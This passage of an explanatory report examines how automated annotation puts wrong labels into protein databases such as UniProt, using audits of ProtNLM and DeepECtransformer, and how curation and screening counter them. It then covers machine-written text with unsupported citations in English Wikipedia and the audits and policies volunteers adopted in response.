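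Gane describes an early version of the evidence search, which looks for the proposed name on the protein's own UniProt page and on the pages of related proteins. This is a reasonable way to catch names the model has made up, but it works poorly for old misannotations, which the model may have learned from those same pages.

Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins by release 2024_04. It is unclear how many of those names remain, because UniProt has since shrunk its main database to make it less repetitive. UniProt moved 125.9 million records to an archive in 2025 and marked nearly 59 million more for removal in 2026, leaving 141 million (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026, *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*). ProtNLM's names made up about 11% of the database in 2024. If that share held,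 about 16 million would remain, but this is a rough guess because the removals affected some groups of organisms far more than others.

UniProt shows readers where a name came from. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that each piece of information in a record points to a publication, a transfer rule or the algorithm that generated it. UniProt also lets users list all the ProtNLM predictions together. But a database that copies the names may not preserve this source information, and copying began almost at once. On October 13, 2022, Andorf (2022) posted files of ProtNLM names for maize genes at MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers. Two of the files list each gene with its previous UniProt description and the new one, and they credit ProtNLM. However, they have no column for the model's score, and they predate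 the stricter rules of 2023, so they still contain any maize names that UniProt later withdrew. Nobody has shown that any particular maize name is wrong.

Copying of ProtNLM's names is documented, but whether a later model has learned them is unknown. The first version could not have learned its own output, because its training data came from 2021. Many other protein models are not at risk because they are not trained on names. ESM-2, for example, learns by filling in hidden amino acids. The models at risk are those that learned protein names from a UniProt release after October 2022, including later versions of ProtNLM itself. In December 2022, Gane said that the team had developed stricter criteria for choosing training names, but did not say whether these excluded ProtNLM's own. No public statement since then appears to answer that question.

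### An audit of 453 enzyme predictions

Inconsistent names reveal some guesses, but finding out how often a model is wrong requires checking its predictions individually. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did this for DeepECtransformer, a network that predicts EC numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues built the network from the sequences of 22 million enzymes in UniProt's April 2018 release, nearly all from TrEMBL (*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, 2023). In their own test, 97% of the predicted numbers matched those in the database. But they had divided the enzymes into training and test sets at random, so many test enzymes probably had close relatives in the training set.

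Kim and colleagues then turned to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It is one of the most studied organisms in the world, yet the evidence for what about 1,600 of its genes do is still insufficient. DeepECtransformer predicted EC numbers for 464 of the proteins. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues examined 453 of these predictions by hand, using several databases and a search of the literature:

| Verdict | Proteins |
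|---|---|
| Correct, with the same function already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct, and confirmed by papers that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Implausible repeats of the same EC number | 126 |

The first three rows add up to 166 correct predictions (37%) and the last two to 245 wrong ones (54%). For 121 of the correct predictions, UniProt listed the same EC number, and 87% of these numbers were already in the release used to train the network. Only three of the 453 predictions were both correct and new to UniProt, although some of the uncertain ones may turn out to be both as well.

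Many of the wrong predictions conflicted with facts that a biologist would have looked up. The network labeled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* does not produce. It assigned another protein, YrhB, the function of QueD, an enzyme that *E. coli* already has. Mutants without QueD lack this activity, so YrhB cannot be supplying it.

The repeats look more like fabrications. The network labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which are sensors that help bacteria respond to their surroundings. None of the 12 resembles any known family of histidine kinases, and databases already listed different, experimentally confirmed functions for eight of them, including one that helps to transport iron. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a network cannot identify a protein's function, it outputs labels that were frequent in its training data. Histidine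 kinases are common, with 29 in *E. coli* alone, so a few extra ones are also easy to overlook.

The team then used a method that estimates how much each amino acid contributes to a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions stood out, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while hardly any stood out in wrong predictions. A database could perhaps use the lack of such positions as a warning, but the team compared only averages for whole categories and did not test whether this would identify individual wrong labels.

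The 54% applies to proteins that other methods had failed to label, and the network would do better on ordinary ones. The evidence of error is stronger for labels that contradict a published experiment than for labels given to too many proteins, although the team did check the repeated labels against known protein families.

### A laboratory test that seemed to confirm a wrong label

Kim and colleagues had also randomly chosen three *E. coli* proteins from different enzyme classes, produced them, and tested them for the predicted activities. All three tests were positive.

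The network had predicted that one of the proteins, YciO, does the same job as the enzyme TsaC. TsaC carries out the first step in a chemical modification of transfer RNAs, the molecules that deliver amino acids when a cell builds proteins. Kim and colleagues mixed YciO with the reaction's starting materials and measured a by-product. They reported an activity about six times the highest published value for the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. They also found that the parts of the sequence the network had relied on matched a known pattern for this type of enzyme.

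De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with *E. coli*'s own TsaC instead. At the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions, TsaC is about 20,000 times as fast. Earlier experiments in living cells had also shown that YciO does not perform TsaC's function. YciO has a large positively charged surface patch that TsaC lacks and that probably binds RNA. In many species, the gene for YciO sits beside one that helps to finish ribosomal RNA, a different kind from the RNA that TsaC helps to modify, so YciO may have a role in that process.

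The likely explanation is that YciO and TsaC descend from copies of one ancestral gene, and that YciO has kept most of the old active site and a trace of the old activity. A test-tube experiment with purified protein and raw materials can detect that trace even if it does nothing useful in the cell. The matching sequence pattern was also real, but both proteins have it, so it could not show which function YciO has. YciO's closest relative in the training data was labeled TsaC, so simple annotation transfer would have made the same mistake. The network gave YciO a confidence score of 0.91, higher than the 0.63 and 0.61 it gave the other two proteins.

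Of those two, YgfF has good support, because an independent classification of its family also points to the predicted function, the oxidation of glucose. The function of YjdM is uncertain. The protein breaks down phosphonoacetate in the test tube, but the enzyme proven to carry out that reaction belongs to an unrelated family, and in most other bacteria the YjdM gene is not near genes for related chemistry.

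Kim and colleagues published these predictions as supplementary data, along with results for 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes. Anyone could import them into a database, but there is no sign that UniProt did. When de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared the predictions with UniProt in August 2024, UniProt still listed YciO as uncharacterized, with no EC number, and did not have the predicted number for any of the 245 proteins in the "wrong" rows. The comparison could have missed imports, however, because the team counted a prediction as correct whenever UniProt listed the same number. About 16 of the matching numbers were not in the 2018 training release, and the team did not trace where UniProt had got them.

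### Where automated names help

A tentative name is often more useful than none because it gives biologists something to search for and test. The Patescibacteria study, for instance, examined tiny bacteria that live on other bacteria and are hard to study in the laboratory. The researchers accepted ProtNLM names with scores of at least 0.5 for 337 proteins, and also ran two conventional methods on the genome. *Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* calls ProtNLM the new standard for annotation from sequence alone. The researchers in that study still compared ProtNLM's names by hand with their own, which also drew on protein structures, and some of the disagreements may have been ProtNLM errors.

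Networks can also find mistakes that older programs made. DeepECtransformer's predictions differed from the labels in the hand-reviewed Swiss-Prot for 26,140 proteins. One, from the alga *Botryococcus braunii*, was labeled "L-lactate dehydrogenase", but the network predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test by Kim and colleagues confirmed the prediction. Given the audit, most of the other conflicting predictions shouldn't go into a database unchecked, but they give curators a good list of records to check.

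It also helps if a model can leave a protein unlabeled. Levy Karin and Steinegger describe ProtREP, a Google program that measures how far a protein is from every known Pfam family and can report that it belongs to none of them. CLEAN, an EC number predictor, outperformed DeepECtransformer in Kim and colleagues' own comparison, but they warn that it assigns an EC number to any sequence, even one that is not an enzyme.

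Much less is known about general-purpose language models. No published audit appears to have checked the models of late 2026 protein by protein, as de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did for DeepECtransformer, so there is no reliable figure for how often they mislabel a protein. Earlier benchmark scores are a poor substitute. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (2025) found significant data leakage in the tests for models that combine protein sequences with text, meaning that the training data contained information from the tests. It also found that the usual ways of scoring text do not measure accuracy properly here. For the algal enzyme, for example, "lactate dehydrogenase" and "malate dehydrogenase" share half their words, so a score based on shared words gives partial credit for the wrong reaction.

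De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite work showing that specialized protein language models predict the first two parts of an EC number accurately but not the last two. Older programs also made overly specific predictions most often in those last two parts. General-purpose models have the clear advantage of being able to read text. Some developers now have a language model take an initial prediction, look up the literature and the biological constraints, and revise the label. Such a system could in principle find that *E. coli* makes no mycothiol. It would not necessarily have corrected YciO's label, because the literature would include the positive laboratory test.

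According to Bateman and colleagues' 2024 paper, UniProt's curators were also evaluating language models that draft summaries of published experiments, and were considering sending draft annotations to the scientists who wrote the papers. A summary can misreport its source, but those scientists can check the draft against their paper and correct it before it becomes a record. Most of the proteins that ProtNLM named had no such paper, so there were no authors who could check the names.

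## Evidence labels, expert review and screening in biological databases

UniProt's oldest defense against wrong labels is to separate expert-reviewed records, kept in Swiss-Prot, from records labeled only by programs, kept in TrEMBL. Swiss-Prot dates from 1986. TrEMBL came later, as faster sequencing produced far more protein sequences than experts could review.

### Expert review and its scale

Curators start work on a reviewed record by looking for relevant papers. LitSuggest, a program they trained on papers they had already used, gives them a weekly list of new ones to assess. Bateman and colleagues (2024) describe how the curators handled a paper about BLVRB, a human enzyme known for helping to break down heme in the fetal liver. The paper showed that BLVRB also attaches nitric oxide groups to certain proteins, including the insulin receptor, which weakens the insulin signal. UniProt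 already listed this modification in more than 60 human proteins, but biologists knew little about which enzymes caused it. The curators summarized the finding in the BLVRB record, added standard terms for the reactions and chemicals, and marked the modified positions in the records of three target proteins.

Expert review takes time. *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (Expasy, 2026) lists 576,073 records in the November 2026 release of Swiss-Prot, drawing on 314,855 references. In January, TrEMBL had 202.6 million records and Swiss-Prot had 574,627 (UniProt, 2026), or about 350 unreviewed records for each reviewed one. Swiss-Prot grew by only 1,446 records between the two releases. At that pace, reviewing all of TrEMBL's January records would take more than 100,000 years. But curators also maintain old records, and the November release has revised annotations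 for 506,048 of them, presumably mostly in bulk.

Expert review seems to keep errors out, since Schnoes and colleagues found far fewer in Swiss-Prot than in the automated databases. Part of the difference may arise because curators favor proteins with good papers, and these proteins are also the easiest to label correctly.

A protein can be labelled reviewed without any experiment on that protein. Expasy lists the evidence that each protein in Swiss-Prot exists. Only 21% have evidence at the protein level, while for 67% the evidence is homology, meaning a resemblance to related proteins. These figures concern existence rather than function, but researchers are unlikely to have tested the function of a protein they have never detected, so for many of these proteins the expert has checked an annotation transferred from a related protein rather than an experiment.

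### Evidence codes

Evidence codes make this difference visible for individual annotations. They belong to the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. A GO annotation links a protein to a term and gives a reference and an evidence code. The new BLVRB activity shows how the code depends on the evidence:

| Basis for the annotation | Evidence code |
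|---|---|
| Researchers measured the activity in BLVRB itself | IDA, inferred from direct assay |
| Researchers altered the gene and observed the effect | IMP, inferred from mutant phenotype |
| A curator copied the term to a similar protein in another species | ISS, inferred from sequence similarity |
| A program assigned the term and no curator checked it | IEA, inferred from electronic annotation |

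All four rows could have the same GO term. A user who wants only experimental evidence can filter out the last two codes, and a developer can do the same before training a model.

In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (2007), Jones, Brown and Baumann studied annotations that curators had made or checked in a March 2006 GO database. They estimated that 49% of the ISS (inferred from sequence similarity) annotations were wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others and 28% to 30% overall. Filtering out the ISS annotations would therefore have cut the error rate by about half, but it would also have left 48% of the sequences (54,551 of 113,802) with no curated annotations.

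Keeping only reviewed records removes more of a database that programs have mostly filled. In January 2026, keeping only Swiss-Prot would have removed more than 99.7% of UniProt's records. Liu, Yee and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaFunctor* that under 0.5% of known protein sequences have GO terms, a figure that presumably leaves out terms assigned by programs. They nevertheless trained their function predictor on Swiss-Prot first, and it outperformed earlier methods on three benchmarks. A small reviewed set can evidently be enough to train a good model, although their result does not show whether adding TrEMBL would have made the model better or worse. A biologist looking up an unreviewed protein, however, would find no record of it in the filtered database.

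Evidence codes can also help stop wrong labels from being copied repeatedly. Jones and colleagues cite a case in which proteins wrongly labeled as IMP dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps make building blocks for DNA and RNA, spread from an older database to Swiss-Prot/TrEMBL, GenBank and RefSeq. Some of the proteins had a pair of domains often found in that enzyme but lacked the domain that defines it. Somebody had inferred the name from similarity, and others then copied it. To prevent this, the GO annotation project at EMBL-EBI does not base new ISS annotations on existing ISS or IEA annotations. A curator may copy a label from a protein with experimental evidence for it, but not from a protein whose own label was copied.

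The codes are less useful for tracing errors after they have spread. Jones and colleagues wanted to follow errors from one ISS annotation to the next but could not, because the stored evidence pointed to a record in another database rather than to a particular annotation in it.

### How reliable the 49% is

Nobody checked these annotations one by one. Jones and colleagues compared each sequence with similar sequences in the database and calculated what share of a similar sequence's GO terms the first sequence also had. They called this share the precision and kept the best match for each sequence. Two proteins can have different terms because they do different things or because an annotation is wrong. To separate these causes, the researchers deliberately corrupted between 2% and 40% of the annotations and watched the precision fall. For annotations other than ISS, it fell along a nearly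 straight line:

precision = 0.758 − 0.706 × share of annotations corrupted.

They then estimated what the precision would be in a database without errors. One estimate, 0.882, assumed that any two matched proteins with at least one term in common would otherwise agree completely. The other, 0.851, came from pairs of proteins annotated by Swiss-Prot, on the assumption that Swiss-Prot had no errors. Extending the line backward to these values gives the error already in the database:

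(0.882 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 18%, and (0.851 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 13%.

For ISS annotations, the line started at 0.305 and had a slope of only −0.282, and both estimates of the error-free precision were about 0.44. These values give an estimated error rate of 49%, but because the slope is shallow, the estimate is sensitive to the error-free precision. If that were 0.39 instead of 0.44, the estimate would drop to about 30%. The method also required exact matches, so it could count as errors both correct but more general terms and true functions that nobody had yet recorded for the other protein. The study is good evidence that ISS annotations were worse than the rest, but weaker evidence that half of them were false.

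Estimated error rates for other curated annotations vary just as widely, from 6.8–8% for protein and gene names in bacterial genomes to 33–43% for Swiss-Prot in the 2005 study of five types of annotation. Much of the variation probably comes from what the researchers counted. Schnoes and colleagues checked only the enzyme family, and a study that also counts wrong locations in the cell or missing GO terms will tend to find more errors. All these estimates are old, and curators have since changed many of the records.

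### Rules that curators can correct in one place

Experts will never review most TrEMBL records individually, so UniProt's curators also write rules for annotating them. A rule in their UniRule system might give a certain name and EC number to every bacterial protein that matches a particular family in InterPro, a database that sorts proteins into families and identifies their domains. The curators base each rule on reviewed Swiss-Prot records. With each release, software tests every TrEMBL record against every rule and adds or updates the annotations (Bateman et al., 2022). UniRule had 8,280 rules in August 2022.

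Wrong labels, such as those almost all databases had given the ureidoglycolate enzymes, are easier to correct if a rule assigned them. A curator can change the rule, and the next release will relabel all the proteins that match. New proteins will get the corrected label too. If programs have instead copied the label from protein to protein, somebody must find and correct every copy.

Rules also keep errors from building up over generations of copying, because they base each label on reviewed records, not on other TrEMBL records. The same two-level arrangement stopped errors from accumulating in the simple copying model. UniRule still makes errors, and how many depends on how well its rules separate similar families. An error in a reviewed record, such as the mislabeled soybean protein in Swiss-Prot, can also mislead the curator who writes a rule. When UniProt corrects a label, other databases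 that have already copied it keep the error until they update.

A second system, ARBA, learns rules automatically from existing annotations and generated 27,338 of them for the same 2022 release. Together, the two systems labeled 121 million records, or 53.4% of TrEMBL, though this figure doesn't measure how many of the labels were correct. Later, 9,141 new ARBA rules produced 119.6 million predictions, about 13,000 per rule, so one bad rule can produce thousands of wrong predictions. But a curator who finds a wrong label can read the rule and see which condition produced it. ProtNLM gives a score with each name, but no condition that a curator could correct.

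### RefSeq and the screening of genomes

RefSeq corrects archive records by replacing their labels. When NCBI accepts a bacterial genome from GenBank, it generally runs its own annotation software on the DNA instead of keeping the submitter's labels. Identical proteins from different genomes can share one record, so a new name appears in all of those genomes at once. This matters because RefSeq is so large, with about 385 million bacterial protein records in the March 2026 release (RefSeq, 2026).

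Fresh labels are more consistent but not necessarily right, and BioCyc's curators, who start from RefSeq's labels, have had to change many of them.

Contamination is a different problem, in which DNA from another organism gets into a sample and then into the published genome. Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues (2019), in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, found human DNA in 2,250 bacterial and archaeal genomes in RefSeq. Annotation programs had mistaken some of it for bacterial genes. Biologists normally treat a similar protein in several species as evidence that the protein is real, but the same human sequences had contaminated many genomes in several laboratories, so the false proteins looked like real families. The team counted 3,437 such entries in the NR and TrEMBL protein databases.

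Programs can find much of this contamination by looking for nearly identical DNA in organisms that are only distantly related. Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) did so in *Terminating contamination* and found more than two million contaminated entries in GenBank, compared with about 114,000 in RefSeq. NCBI has since developed FCS-GX, which compares a genome with sequences from many groups of organisms and flags any stretch that seems to come from the wrong group. It screens most genomes in six seconds to ten minutes, so submitters can run it before a genome enters the archive.

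*Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of screening 1.6 million GenBank assemblies with the FCS-GX program. The screen found 36.8 billion contaminated bases, 0.16% of the total, half of them in just 161 assemblies. NCBI then reduced detected contamination in RefSeq to 0.01% of bases. Such measured results are rare for safeguards, although this figure counts only contamination the program can detect. DNA from a close relative of the sequenced organism is much harder to detect. Errors in a protein's recorded function are harder still to screen for, because a DNA sequence is often enough to identify which organisms it came from but seldom enough to establish what its protein does.

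### Tests against experiments that come later

Database curators who want to use a new prediction program need to know how often it is right about proteins nobody has studied. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a series of contests, provides a fair test. The organizers publish a list of proteins without experimental annotations, and teams predict GO terms for them by a deadline. Over the following months, biologists publish new experiments and curators enter the results. The organizers then score only the predictions for proteins that gained experimental annotations during that time. The programs cannot have learned those annotations from the databases, because curators added them after the deadline.

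In the first contest, teams received about 48,000 proteins. The organizers scored 54 methods on the 866 proteins that had since gained experimental annotations. Radivojac, Clark and colleagues (2013) report in *A large-scale evaluation of computational protein function prediction* that the best methods clearly beat simply copying annotations from similar sequences, but still had considerable room for improvement.

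The usual score is Fmax. Each predicted term has a confidence value, and the organizers try different cutoffs. At each cutoff they calculate the precision *p*, the share of predicted terms that experiments support, and the recall *r*, the share of experimentally supported terms that the program predicted. Fmax is the highest value of 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*) at any cutoff. Liu and colleagues report that AlphaFunctor scored 0.698 for molecular functions and 0.599 for biological processes on data from the third contest. If precision and recall were equal, 0.698 would mean that experiments did not support about 30% of the predicted terms. Some of those terms may still be true, because nobody tests a protein for every possible function. AlphaFunctor was tested years after the contest, when the answers were public, so its developers had to keep those answers out of the training data themselves.

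CAFA depends on the quality of the later experiments. Evidence like the test-tube result for YciO, the *E. coli* protein with a trace of another enzyme's activity, could make a wrong prediction look right.

Contests can keep a poor program from adding errors to a database, though they do not remove the errors already there. UniProt held one for predicting where proteins bind metals and supplied a test set of a million proteins. Bateman and colleagues report in their 2024 paper that all the contest entries had many false positives. UniProt's curators also helped prepare data for the fifth CAFA contest, which went better, and UniProt may use some of the successful code.

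### Fewer records and the cost of checking them

UniProt has also reduced the number of records it must annotate. Since release 2026_02, it has limited TrEMBL mainly to reference proteomes. A proteome is the full set of proteins from one genome, and a reference proteome is one chosen to represent its species. Exceptions include proteins with a known three-dimensional structure or experimental GO annotations. Raposo, Martinez Marin and colleagues (2026), in *A novel method to select Reference Proteomes in UniProt*, report that UniProt now has 43% fewer proteins but covers 34% more species. *E. coli* alone had 1,629 proteomes, many nearly identical.

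When a species has several similar proteomes, software picks the one with the highest score:

score = 11,001*M* + 1,000*P* + 5,000(*C* − *F*) + 5,000*R*.

*M* is 1 if curators have chosen the proteome, and *P* is 1 if the software chose it before; each is otherwise 0. *C* and *F* are the shares of expected genes that are complete and fragmented, and *R* measures how well the proteome represents the proteins of its species. The terms other than *M* add up to at most 11,000, so a proteome chosen by curators always scores higher than one they did not choose.

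None of these terms measures whether the labels are correct. UniProt excludes genomes with known quality problems, such as contamination, which should remove some false proteins. Removing near-duplicates removes repeated labels, both wrong and correct, and Raposo and colleagues did not measure whether the share of wrong labels fell.

Proteins that leave the main database remain in UniParc, UniProt's sequence archive. Proteome files there show the names from the original genome records, according to UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025), so a user may get the submitter's old label without UniProt's later corrections. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder found that the losses are very uneven. When records archived in earlier years are counted, UniProt was keeping 62.5% of the proteins of plants, animals and other eukaryotes, but only 22.6% of those of archaea, single-celled organisms that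 are often hard to grow in a laboratory. One InterPro entry was due to lose all 686 of its proteins. Researchers who study the groups with heavy losses will have to rely more on archives, which have less quality control.

Expert time is the scarcest resource. Salaries for curators and software developers make up 70% of UniProt's main costs, according to UniProt's blog, which also cites an estimate that the database saves or earns its users between €373 million and €565 million a year. In October 2026, the European Commission granted UniProt €30 million (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). Outside researchers can help by sending in papers and annotations through a simple form, without waiting for a sequence's original submitter to act. By the summer of 2024, UniProt curators had reviewed all 3,967 of these submissions, which had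 led to updates of 3,504 of the database's 246 million proteins.

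## Machine-written text in English Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, unlike UniProt's paid curators, but they must cite a published source for any claim a reader is likely to challenge. This rule protects readers only if the source did not get the claim from Wikipedia. Published sources sometimes took claims from Wikipedia long before chatbots existed.

### Circular citation before chatbots

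In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up and gave no source. British newspapers began to use it, and Wikipedia then cited a 2010 article in one of them, the Telegraph, as evidence. The citation was still there in 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in the New Yorker article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*. Randall found no use of the name online from before the edit. But a volunteer who checked only the reference would have found a national newspaper supporting the name.

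Some hoaxes lasted even longer. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) mentions Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god who had a Wikipedia article for nine years, until 2015. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never happened, lasted from 2007 to 2012. These hoaxes went unnoticed because few people read or watch the pages on such obscure subjects.

The coati's false name went uncited for two years until a newspaper provided a source, but a chatbot can write a false claim and a citation for it in the same sentence.

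### An audit of 178 flagged articles

The best evidence on what chatbots have added to English Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write articles as coursework. It brings in about 19% of the site's new active editors. In fall 2025, students in 343 courses added about five million words and 49,500 references, according to Wiki Education's *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (2026).

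*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published by Wiki Education in January 2026, describes how its staff checked new articles from their programs after they began to see more student text with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. They ran all 3,078 new articles produced since 2022 through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, about 6%. None of the 178 dated from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the flagged share rose with each term after that. About half of the staff then spent a month of the summer checking the flagged articles.

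Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had invented references, which was fewer than expected. More than two-thirds had failed verification, where an article cites a real source for a claim that the source does not contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

Wiki Education does not explain why invented sources were so rare. One likely reason is that many chatbots now search the web and so cite pages that exist, even when those pages do not support what the chatbot wrote. The two-thirds figure is not a rate of false statements, because a sentence that fails verification may well be true even though the reader cannot tell from the cited source.

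### Why failed verification is hard to catch

Suppose that Varnholt's *Soundings in Lake Ormsund* were a real book that never gives the lake's depth. One catalog search is often enough to raise serious doubts about whether a book exists, but a volunteer who looks this one up will find it with the right author, year and subject, and will probably move on. To discover the problem, the volunteer has to get the book and read the cited page. If the depth isn't on that page, the page number may just be wrong, so the volunteer has to look through the rest of the book as well. An article with 40 citations may need 40 such checks, some of them in books or journals that the volunteer cannot get for free.

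Volunteers mark claims that have no source with a "citation needed" tag. El Louadi reports that more than 604,000 pages had at least one of these tags in June 2025. A claim with a plausible but useless citation is much harder to spot, and it gets no tag until somebody has read the source.

Wiki Education's staff say that most of the edits they removed had looked acceptable at first. Volunteer editors evidently found some of the text acceptable too, since they withdrew the staff's proposals to delete several articles that the staff considered entirely fabricated. The staff moved recent articles back to "sandboxes", draft pages outside the encyclopedia, and cut others down to a few sentences. They believe that this work took far longer than the students had spent producing the articles.

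Some machine-written text had already spread within Wikipedia. In a handful of cases, Pangram flagged a student's draft because the student had started by copying a chatbot-written section of an existing article, presumably with its citations. Later models may well have learned from such passages, but Wiki Education did not trace any particular claim into a model's answers.

### The missing comparison group

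Wiki Education checked only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so nobody knows how many of the others would have failed the same check. People also cite sources carelessly, as Petroni and colleagues showed in *Improving Wikipedia verifiability with AI* (2023). Their program looks for weak citations and suggests replacements. For the 10% of citations that the program rated least likely to support their claims, human judges preferred its replacement 70% of the time.

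The test was also strict. As Wiki Education describes it, an article failed if it contained even one sentence that its source did not support. Many long articles by careful people must contain such a sentence, so the two-thirds figure alone can't show that chatbots made Wikipedia's citations worse.

In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, which is much harder to attribute to ordinary carelessness. A student who had even skimmed the sources would have got some of the sentences right. Many instructors reached the same conclusion when they tried to verify their own students' text, although they too checked only text that Pangram had flagged.

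A proper comparison would not be difficult. The same list contained 2,900 articles that Pangram had not flagged, written for the same courses. Staff could mix a random sample of these with flagged articles and check them all without knowing which were which. The result would show how much of the damage is new, and whether volunteers who use a detector find more bad citations than they would by picking articles at random. Unsupported sentences in the flagged articles would have to be removed whatever the result, regardless of who wrote them.

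### What happened when students got warnings

From the fall of 2025, Wiki Education ran its students' edits through Pangram almost immediately and sent an automatic email when it flagged something. A new training module told students never to paste chatbot text into Wikipedia. Of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, only 314 concerned live articles. Most came from early exercises in sandboxes, so staff could often reach students before they published any of the text.

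Only 5% of the participants that fall had an alert for a live article. Wiki Education had projected, from the trend in earlier terms, that about 25% would add AI text. The difference is large, but it relies on that projection, and there were no classes without warnings to compare with.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a mid-year update, reports that the flagged share of student work peaked in the spring of 2025 and has since dropped to just above 10%. This figure is a share of the students' content, and most of the flagged text is in drafts and exercises. The 5% counts people who put flagged text into live articles, so the difference between the two figures does not mean that AI use doubled after the fall.

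The drop may be smaller than it appears. Pangram flagged none of the student edits from 2015 up to the release of ChatGPT, so it rarely flags human work as AI-generated, at least with this kind of text. But Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Some students may have stopped using chatbots to write, while others may have started disguising the output with "humanizer" programs.

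The staff do not treat a flag as proof. They remove the text from the live article and ask the student to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph of the source that supports it. If the student can do this, the text may go back. This is sensible because the student is best placed to do the work. A student who wrote from the sources can find the paragraphs fairly quickly, while one who pasted from a chatbot has to do the reading they should have done first. The check also works if Pangram is wrong about who wrote the text.

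### How much of Wikipedia is machine-written

Students on a supervised course are not typical of Wikipedia's editors, and estimates for the whole site are scarce. *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* (Bayer, 2024) describes the best-known estimate. Researchers ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 articles created in August 2024 and found that as many as 5% contained significant AI-generated content. They had set the detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles written before chatbots, so up to about 29 of the roughly 145 flagged articles could be false alarms. The detectors will also have missed some AI text, particularly where somebody had edited it.

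That figure is more than two years old. A later analysis, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, puts the impact of language models at about 1% in certain subject categories. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%, because the earlier estimate covers only new articles, while the later one covers article content in selected categories, where most of the text is likely to be older than ChatGPT. There seems to be no published estimate for articles created since Wikipedia tightened its rules in 2026.

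### Translations with added claims

In early 2026, volunteers found errors in translations supported by the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of language models. OKA had published more than 1,500 articles. The errors appeared even though translating with a language model should be safer than writing from scratch with one, because the original article already contains the claims and citations.

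404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors in several translated articles. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia volunteer, found that the page did not mention the family. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on completely unrelated material. Other translations had swapped one source for another or added sentences with no source. Lebleu had checked the first few translations on a list rather than looking for bad ones, so the errors were probably not rare, but the sample was too small to estimate a rate.

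The working conditions may have contributed. In a job posting, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or little more than two dollars an hour for full-time work. It expected 5 to 20 articles a week. A translator producing 20 in 40 hours would have two hours for each, including checking sources. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that OKA paid by the hour and had no fixed quota. He also said that some of the bad cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, which in hindsight was a warning sign.

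The volunteers decided against banning OKA's translations altogether but agreed that a translator who received four justified warnings within six months for content that failed verification would be blocked at the next offense. Other editors may then delete that translator's work without checking it line by line, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

OKA responded by adding a second language model that checks each finished draft against the original for discrepancies. Zimmermann says that early results are good and that the model supplements human review rather than replacing it. The comparison could plausibly catch an added sentence, because the model has both texts. It could not check whether page 40 of a French history book supports a claim unless the model also had the book. If the original article had a bad citation, a faithful translation would carry it into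 English and still pass the comparison.

### From volunteer clean-up to a ban

Wikipedia's defenses began when a few volunteers noticed unnatural prose. They asked ChatGPT for similar text, compared the results and listed the phrases it used often, as Lebleu explains in 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. In 2023 they set up WikiProject AI Cleanup to search for and remove machine-written text. The search was slow, and deletion was slower because the community normally discusses an article for a week before deleting it, while a chatbot can write a replacement in under a minute.

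In August 2025, volunteers agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written articles without the usual discussion. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an article qualifies if it still contains words that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or if its citations are plainly bogus. Bogus citations include papers that do not exist and real papers on unrelated subjects, such as a study of beetles in an article about computer science.

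These criteria are sensible for a rule that lets one person delete an article, because anyone can confirm them in a few minutes. For the same reason, they miss claims that the cited sources do not support, which Wiki Education found in most of its flagged articles.

Under a guideline that took effect on November 24, 2025, editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not stop editors from adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles. In December, Wikipedia began using an automatic filter that logs edits with signs of AI text.

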